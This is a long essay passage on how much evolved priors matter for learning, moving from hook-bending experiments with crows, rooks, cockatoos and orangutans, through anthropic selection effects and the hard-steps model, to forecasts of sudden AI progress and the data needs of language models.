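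These experiments tested how crows use sticks, and the evidence on bending them came from wild crows. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, briefly held 18 wild crows in aviaries and watched them make 85 hooked stick tools. Ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts of some or all of their tools. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled it with the beak, but one wedged it in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done. Betty had grown up in the wild before her capture, so she may have been following a familiar routine.

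Rutz and colleagues point out that the original experiment lacked a simple control, a task in which bending the wire would not help. If Betty had bent the wire in that task too, her bending probably would not have come from seeing that she needed a hook.

But the routine does not explain everything Betty did. Wild crows make the hook from the joint where a twig meets its branch, and bend only the shaft. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* notes that Betty would still have been applying an old action to a new material for a new purpose. In a later experiment, she learned over several trials to bend straight aluminium strips and straighten U-shaped ones.

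Routine use in the wild does not prove that bending is innate either, since eight of the 18 crows did not do it and the others could have learned it. Even the evidence on pandanus tools is mixed. One of the hand-reared crows that had never seen tool use promptly cut working tools from the leaves, but captive adults that were skilled with sticks and had no experience of making pandanus tools did not.

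Other birds make better tests because they are less likely to have a special prior for making hooks. Researchers have never seen rooks, which belong to the crow family, using tools to find food in the wild. In 2009, Chris Bird and Nathan Emery reported that hand-raised rooks could bend wire into hooks. The University of Cambridge quoted Emery as calling this "the first unambiguous evidence of animal insight".

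However, the rooks had already used ready-made hooks. *Insightful problem solving in birds* (Bownds, 2009) reports an exchange of letters in which Lind and colleagues asked whether the rooks had reached the solution through a series of rewarded steps. Bird and Emery replied that rewarded steps alone could not explain a new behaviour such as making a hook. Rooks also build nests from twigs, so they may have inherited some of the necessary movements.

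Goffin's cockatoos nest in tree holes, so they lack even this head start. In *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017) gave 13 cockatoos straight wire and a bucket in a tube, and three eventually bent the wire into working hooks.

| | Betty | Rooks | Goffin's cockatoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use in the wild | Habitual | None seen for finding food | Some individuals |
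| Experience with ready-made hooks | Yes | Yes | Two of the three successful birds |
| Birds that made hooks | 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 13 |
| First success | Second trial | First trial for three, fourth for the other | None on the first trial |

Moneypenny, the cockatoo that had never seen a hook, first succeeded in her ninth session. She had bent the wire into hook-like shapes in seven of the previous eight, which could have been play, frustration or an attempt to solve the problem. Laumer and colleagues doubt that random handling and rewards could explain the birds' success, because the birds had to complete a long series of actions before getting any food. But once such a series has succeeded, learned values like those in Lind's model of ravens could make the earlier steps rewarding too.

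All 13 cockatoos had already made straight stick tools, and all had watched an experimenter wrap the wire around a pen, which showed them that it would keep its shape. Researchers have since found wild Goffin's cockatoos that make sets of tools, but an inherited routine is unlikely because only some individuals do this and each captive bird has its own way of holding a tool.

*Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (Laumer, Call and colleagues, 2018) reports that captive orangutans, which also have no habit of making hooks, solved the problem too. Children find it surprisingly hard. In earlier studies, children up to the age of five generally failed, and most did not succeed until they were eight.

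Birds can therefore learn to make hooks without a prior for bending tools. Such a prior may have helped Betty, who succeeded much sooner than the cockatoos, but one crow is weak evidence for a difference between species. The cockatoos may depend on a more general prior. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* proposes that all animal tool use begins with a built-in motivation to combine objects. An animal that enjoys putting things together will make many discoveries without having a specific prior for them.

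### Which priors are general

The clearest examples of narrow priors concern what an animal approaches, what it eats and which movements it tries first. A cuttlefish's taste for shrimp and a crow's habit of poking sticks into holes each suit a particular way of life. The preference for faces is broader, since it works for many species, but it still helps only with finding other animals. Grouping images that appear close together in time could help an animal learn about almost anything visible, and a motivation to combine objects could lead to many kinds of tools.

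This pattern fits Marblestone's proposal that evolution specifies the goals of learning in more detail than its methods. Many of the narrow priors also guide more general learning. The chick's rough preference for animals directs imprinting, and the young crow's stereotyped movements give it something to practise.

The evidence is biased, though, because controlled rearing works best in animals that can look after themselves from the start, and these may be the ones that most need innate skills. Nobody can raise a crow, a parrot or an ape from birth without a caregiver. The hand-reared crows, for example, had human foster parents, as well as toys and plenty of twigs. The best evidence about innate knowledge in birds therefore comes from chickens, which are not known for solving unfamiliar problems.

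Controlled rearing also cannot easily distinguish innate knowledge from very fast learning, because the animal may learn from what it sees during the test.

Raising animals with unnatural experience might reveal more about how specific their priors are than depriving them of experience does. Researchers could raise chicks in virtual worlds with consistent rules that don't exist in nature, for example one in which every object changes colour when it turns left. If the chicks learned such rules as easily as natural ones, their learning would be very general. In the experiments with jerky motion, which are a step in this direction, the chicks learned poorly. But a network that learns by grouping successive images should also have trouble when the images jump about, so this failure may reflect one broad assumption about time rather than detailed innate knowledge of objects.

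## How much repeated evolution proves, about animals and about AI

Rearing experiments can identify an animal's priors, but they cannot show how hard those priors were to evolve. Researchers usually judge that difficulty by counting the lineages that became good learners. This count is harder to interpret than it looks because humans belong to one of those lineages.

### Why human existence proves so little

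Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. The argument assumes that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. To examine this assumption, Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. In one, good learning algorithms are plentiful and small improvements lead from the first nervous systems to a human brain, so most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. In the other, such algorithms are so rare that they evolve on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

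Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did. We would therefore find ourselves here whether the odds were high or low, just as a survey of lottery winners would find that everyone had won. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. It applies to every step that human evolution required, including the origin of life and of nerve cells.

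This bias mostly doesn't affect the evidence from crows and octopuses, because humans could have evolved without them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. After finding it on Earth, we should think the 100% figure is a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure. Similarly, complex learning in octopuses is evidence that such learning is not extremely hard to evolve from a wormlike ancestor.

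### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You then discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

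| | Odds of heads to tails before you see your room number | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1 |

Under self-sampling, the room number strongly favours heads, because heads puts everyone in the first ten rooms, while tails puts only 1% of people there. Under self-indication, tails starts with a hundredfold advantage because it creates a hundred times as many people, and the room number cancels that advantage.

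Under self-sampling, as described above, human existence does not favour either easy or hard evolution of intelligence. Self-indication makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because easy evolution would produce that many times more planets with observers like us. Under this rule, even biological evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. But self-indication does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because if intelligence always appeared quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that their planet had taken 4.5 billion years to produce them.

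Many people think this is too strong a conclusion to draw from the mere fact of existing. Self-indication also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. Self-sampling has a difficulty too, since its results depend on who counts as a fellow observer. If only people who know they are in the first ten rooms count, the room number no longer favours heads. The arguments below use self-sampling because, under self-indication, the evidence from birds and octopuses hardly matters.

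### Reliable does not mean cheap

A simple calculation shows what repetition can and cannot establish. Suppose there are three hypotheses about general learning, all equally likely at first:

- Luck: each lineage had only a 1% chance of evolving it.
- Cheap: each lineage had a 50% chance, and the search was short.
- Costly but reliable: each lineage also had a 50% chance, but the search took hundreds of millions of years of selection.

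The human lineage does not count as evidence, because observers will always find that their own lineage evolved intelligence. That leaves birds and octopuses, and both evolved it. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of this result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Chance that both succeed | Probability afterwards |
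|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.02% |
| Cheap | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 49.99% |
| Costly but reliable | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 49.99% |

Two successes almost eliminate luck as an explanation, but the other two hypotheses remain equally likely, and ten more successes would not separate them. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (Lingam and Loeb, 2018) mentions a "long fuse" model of evolution, in which every step is likely but slow. In that model, many lineages could reach the same result, but each would still need a long time.

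Dates could help to separate the hypotheses. Parrots and songbirds appeared more than 200 million years after the bird and mammal lines split, later than expected if the search was short. But the delay could also mean that earlier birds had little use for better learning, or that some extinct dinosaurs were clever and left no sign of it.

### What the lineages have in common

The calculation assumes that birds and octopuses succeeded independently of each other and of humans. Birds clearly did not, since they inherited a pallium and a dopamine system from the same ancestor as mammals. In the extreme case where this inheritance made their success certain, birds would provide no evidence, and octopuses alone would lower the probability that luck is the explanation only to about 1%. Octopuses are the more independent case, but the evidence that they are general learners is weaker. If birds provided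 no evidence and octopuses turned out not to be general learners, the probability of luck would return to one in three.

Even octopuses share an ancestor with humans. Suppose that ancestor had a feature that appears on only one in a million planets with life, and that gave each descendant lineage a 50% chance of evolving general learning. Humans needed the feature too, so every human-like observer would find it in their ancestors. The chance that both birds and octopuses succeed would again be 0.25, and we could learn nothing from their success about how rare the feature was. Shulman and Bostrom suggest nerve cells as a possible example, since they think nervous systems evolved only once, though some biologists think comb jellies evolved theirs separately. The feature might also be an obscure piece of genetic machinery, like the opsins that all eyes inherited, but not yet identified.

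Lineages can also share favourable surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom mention the laws of physics, the layout of the solar system and the Earth's geology. A more specific example is the extinction 66 million years ago that killed the large dinosaurs. If mammals and birds could evolve large brains only after it had removed their competitors, both benefited from the same lucky event. Shulman and Bostrom think most such conditions would pose little difficulty for AI designers, whose work does not depend on events like this extinction.

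Competition between lineages has a smaller effect on the calculation. Where general learning evolves easily, rivals may often fill the available niches first. If that reduces the chance that both birds and octopuses succeed from 0.25 to 0.05, the final probability of the luck explanation is 0.1% instead of 0.02%.

Failures matter much more, because the calculation so far includes only two lineages that biologists chose for their success. Each additional lineage that had the same chance and failed makes luck a more likely explanation.

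| Successes | Failures | Probability of luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 16% |
| 2 | 20 | 99% |

Two successes and 20 failures would fit a chance of about 9% better than either 1% or 50%, so the last figure should not be taken literally. But it shows how much the result depends on which lineages count as failures. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who pointed out that of more than 28 animal phyla, only the one that includes vertebrates evolved intelligence, with a doubtful second case in the cephalopods. Counting every phylum would clearly favour luck as the explanation. But sponges and clams may have had no use for better learning, so they hardly count as failures. Without a rule set in advance for which lineages to include, the number of failures could be anything from none to thousands.

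Shulman and Bostrom compare clever animals with chess programs, which beat every human player but cannot easily be adapted to other work. Crows or octopuses may similarly use algorithms that serve them well but would not produce human abilities even in a larger brain. If so, their success is evidence about how hard those algorithms are to evolve, but not about how hard human-level intelligence is to evolve.

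### The hard-steps model

Timing, like repetition, can provide evidence that gets around the selection effect. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used it to argue that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared fairly late in the period when the Earth can support life. Carter saw no reason for evolution to take about as long as a star lasts, since he thought the two processes were unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that observers exist only on the few planets where it evolved unusually quickly.

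In Carter's model, such planets have passed through several hard steps, evolutionary changes so unlikely that the expected wait for each exceeds the planet's habitable life. The chance that one hard step has happened grows roughly in proportion to time. For *n* steps that must happen in order, the chance that all have happened grows as time to the power *n*, so doubling the time makes completing seven steps 128 times as likely.

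The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets that complete all *n* steps within 5.6 billion years, the share that finish within the first 4.5 billion is (4.5/5.6)^*n*.

| Number of hard steps | Share that finish as early as the Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1% |

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson calculated a 21% chance for seven steps, and the formula gives 21.6%. Shulman and Bostrom take this as a sign that there were fewer than eight steps. Their conclusion is too strict, because an outcome with a 21% chance is not very surprising. The timing is much better evidence against 20 steps or more.

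Carter first proposed only one or two hard steps, because he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for about another five billion years. As estimates of the remaining time fell, a larger number fit better. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) also distinguishes the view that the origin of life was itself a hard step from the view that life starts easily and the hard steps come later.

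The model implies that we can't tell from a successful planet's history how hard each of its hard steps was. Hanson explains why with an example about locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Most attempts fail, but in a successful one the three hardest locks might take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. These times are similar even though one lock is a hundred times as hard as another, because any attempt in which one of them took much longer would have failed.

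The timing of evolution does give some information about when the hard steps occurred. Suppose there were five, the last of them recent, and each of the other four was equally likely to occur at any time in the Earth's history. The chance that at least one of those four occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated is only about 0.5%, which supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that this period probably contained at most one hard step. For the 320 million years since the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, the chance is about 25%, so timing alone does not rule out another hard step between that ancestor and humans.

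### Were there any hard steps?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. General learning in animals is not on the list, so even if all five steps were extremely unlikely, crows and octopuses could have evolved easily once animals existed.

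The candidates seem to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them unlikely. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this. An early success can prevent later ones by filling the niche, or by changing the environment. For instance, the first life could have eaten any life that began later, or filled the air with oxygen and so made new beginnings chemically impossible.

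Other successes may have died out and left no trace. Plants owe their photosynthesis to bacteria that an ancient cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba in the genus *Paulinella* took in a different line of photosynthetic bacteria about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and then died out, nobody could tell that this had happened twice.

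Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by changes in the environment. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen did not settle near its present level until 420 to 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. If low oxygen caused the delay, the delay does not show that human evolution depended on luck. But oxygen reached this level well before the bird and mammal lines split, so oxygen alone cannot explain why clever birds and mammals took another 300 million years to appear.

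Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any single transition might have been delayed until the environment was right. But he argues that the gaps between the major transitions are roughly equal, and similar to the time the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this, whereas a series of environmental delays would match it only by coincidence. He also thinks something must have been extremely unlikely for the universe to look as empty as it does.

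The even spacing is weaker evidence than it sounds. The gaps average 0.84 billion years but differ by a factor of two or three, the dates of some transitions are uncertain, and researchers chose the five from a longer list of candidates. The universe could also be empty for other reasons. Hanson allows for steps that a planet gets only one chance at, and Mills and colleagues suggest that these might include the planet's starting mass and chemistry.

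### Human-like intelligence evolved once

Lineweaver argues that human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build a radio telescope, is not a convergent feature of evolution. He chose this definition because astronomers search for intelligent aliens by listening for radio signals. Some astronomers had cited fossils that seemed to show brains growing steadily larger relative to bodies. Lineweaver replies that people notice this trend only because humans have the largest relative brain size. Charting nose length in the same way for elephants would make it look as if evolution favours long noses. Most lineages kept brains of about the same relative size after separating from the human line.

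He admits that dolphins and birds evolved larger brains separately, but thinks their shared ancestry explains it. The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans, about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and genes that had been adjusting brains for some 500 million years. Its descendants could change in only a limited number of ways, so some of them were bound to change in the same way.

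The elephant example is a good argument against a general trend towards intelligence. It is weaker against the claim that crows and octopuses are good learners, which can be true even if most animals have not become cleverer. Lineweaver's point about shared ancestry is stronger, but he overstates it by measuring independence in time. He calculates that animals with separately evolved eyes have been independent for only about 12% of the history of life. Most of their shared history came before animals existed, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of an eye or a brain they inherited.

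The absence of radio telescopes built by octopuses or dolphins, which Lineweaver points out, is weak evidence that human-like intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to develop technology will always find that no other has done so before it, and Shulman and Bostrom note that it may then prevent others from following. Humans have caused many extinctions and may have contributed to the disappearance of other human species such as the Neanderthals. There has also been very little time for a second species to appear. If a second species typically took 10 million years to appear, the chance that one would do so in the roughly 100,000 years since human-like intelligence evolved would be only 1%.

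In a later review, *A Lonely Universe* (2022), Lineweaver adds that the standard examples of convergence, such as eyes and wings, all come from the one branch of life with complex cells. The study he reviews concluded from the timing of evolution that intelligent life is rare, but found that this conclusion would not hold if life had started twice on Earth. A second origin of life would share no ancestor with the first, so it would be stronger evidence than birds and octopuses, which do share one.

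### From evolution to engineers

Chalmers and Moravec's argument must also show that if general learning was not hard for evolution to produce, it is not hard for engineers either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this step relies on confidence in human problem-solving, which has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the evolutionary argument.

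The gap between what repeated evolution proves about animals and what it proves about AI depends on how much searching evolution needed to produce intelligence. If a few lucky changes were enough, engineers could find something similar by experimenting. If each lineage needed hundreds of millions of years of selection, the search was reliable only because evolution had enormous resources. No computer can repeat that search by brute force, so engineers would have to rely on shortcuts.

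Engineers have several advantages over evolution. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They can study working brains, which evolution could not do. They can also abandon a bad design more easily. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an early nervous system that works well but cannot be scaled up, and that fills every niche before a better kind can evolve. Evolution might then never produce human-level intelligence, whereas researchers stuck with a similar design could start again. But animals already had the real world to learn in, while engineers have to simulate a world or build robots.

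### Whether one new algorithm could cause a sudden advance

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His main evidence is again the fairly uniform human cortex, with its roughly 100 million repeating units. He expects that someone will discover how this core works, probably within 5 to 25 years, and that the resulting AI will need remarkably little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system to human level. He thinks that once the new approach looked at all impressive, surpassing humans in nearly everything would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time.

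Selection effects do not undermine this argument, because it does not depend on how often such brains evolve. One working brain is enough to show that such an algorithm is possible, and the size of the genome limits how complicated its instructions can be. But neither fact shows that the algorithm is easy to find. Byrnes accepts this, because neuroscientists have searched for it for decades without success.

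The three positions on animal intelligence have different implications for Byrnes's forecast. If general learning is easy to reach, many designs should work, and engineers may already have one. Further progress would then come mainly from larger systems and better data, with no missing algorithm to cause a sudden jump. But if every design so far lacks something simple, many small groups could find it and run it on existing chips, as Byrnes expects.

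A sudden advance is least likely if each lineage needed its own search for specific priors. Researchers would then have to find suitable priors for many kinds of work, or train systems on enough data to replace them, and no single discovery would be enough. A sudden advance is slightly more likely under Marblestone's version. A new general algorithm could help with every kind of work at once, but it might still need many well-chosen learning goals to become as capable as a person.

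If the common ancestors had already evolved the hardest part of intelligence, the implications for AI depend on whether AI already has an equivalent. If the crucial ingredient is simple associative learning, engineers have had it for decades and the breakthrough is in the past. But if it is something they have not recognised, finding it could lead to rapid progress, because evolution needed comparatively little further search once that ingredient was in place.

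Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, think the important ingredients are older than nervous systems. They argue that evolution found a "scalable recipe for intelligence" that current AI does not follow. In one of their examples, a tadpole can learn from what it sees through an eye transplanted to its tail, even though the eye connects to the spinal cord instead of the brain. No ancestor had such a body, so this learning cannot depend on a prior for where eyes belong. Their recipe consists of five broad principles, including the way bodies assemble themselves and keep rebuilding their abilities. A recipe this broad is unlikely to be a single sudden discovery, and it is not clear that a machine would need all five principles.

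A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts that a new kind of AI may appear but disputes that it would advance so suddenly. In the commenter's view, researchers would probably build a less efficient version first and make up for its weaknesses with huge data centres. They could also combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card, someone would have used far more computing power to automate much of AI research. The commenter also argues that a simple core does not guarantee fast progress. The main ideas behind language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet reaching the models of 2025 took many years of research.

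Byrnes compares the future system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and soon surpassed humans. The commenter estimates that in Go, going from skilled human play to well beyond the best players would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. The delay could be short if spare chips were available, or long if companies had to build them. The commenter's case seems stronger on this point, because evolution also produced cruder brains before better ones. Still, an early version might not attract enough attention for anyone to give it a data centre.

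### What the AI models of 2026 show

Byrnes also predicted in 2025 that language models would remain research tools rather than become autonomous researchers. If he is wrong, they could discover whatever algorithm they are missing. He does not think this would change much, because his main concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

Language models are evidence that a system can acquire very general abilities without the narrow priors that animals have. A transformer makes few assumptions about its subject, and the same basic design can learn language, mathematics and images. A comment on *Foom and Doom 1* goes further, noting that several other architectures perform about as well as the transformer and inferring that most of the gains come from scale. This resembles the argument that many brain designs support general learning, and it has the same weakness. Engineers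 trained these architectures by similar methods on similar text, so their successes are no more independent than those of birds and mammals.

The amount of text they need is a reason for caution. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, so the model received roughly 100,000 times as much language. The comparison exaggerates the model's inefficiency, because children also learn by seeing and acting, and no child learns as many facts. But an animal that needed nearly that much experience would die before it could use what it had learned. The gap fits the view that priors save time, even where learning could eventually succeed without them.

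The text also came from people, so a model trained on it learns from the results of human perception, curiosity and reasoning, all of which depended on evolved priors. Karpathy makes a similar point when he compares pretraining to a crude form of evolution. Language models may therefore have replaced innate priors with data that those priors helped to produce, and their success does not show that a generic learner could have reached the same abilities without such data.

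Byrnes's example of what such a learner would have to do comes from deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to learn from and created one among themselves. A language model trained without any grammatical text, by contrast, would not start producing grammar. A commenter replies with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which artificial agents in a shared simulated world began to use symbols with interpretable meanings. The agents' languages were very simple, but they had no human language to copy.

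Vision provides a closer comparison with animals. The networks that Pandey and colleagues trained in virtual chick chambers needed no more visual experience than a chick, and no human text. So generic designs do not always need enormous amounts of data, at least to recognise a single object. To extend this approach to the tasks that crows solve, researchers could give an artificial agent a body, a few simple rewards and no more experience than a young crow gets. If it learned to use unfamiliar tools, that would support the claim that general learning needs few priors much more strongly than anything a language model can do. If it failed, researchers could add priors one at a time to see which made the difference.
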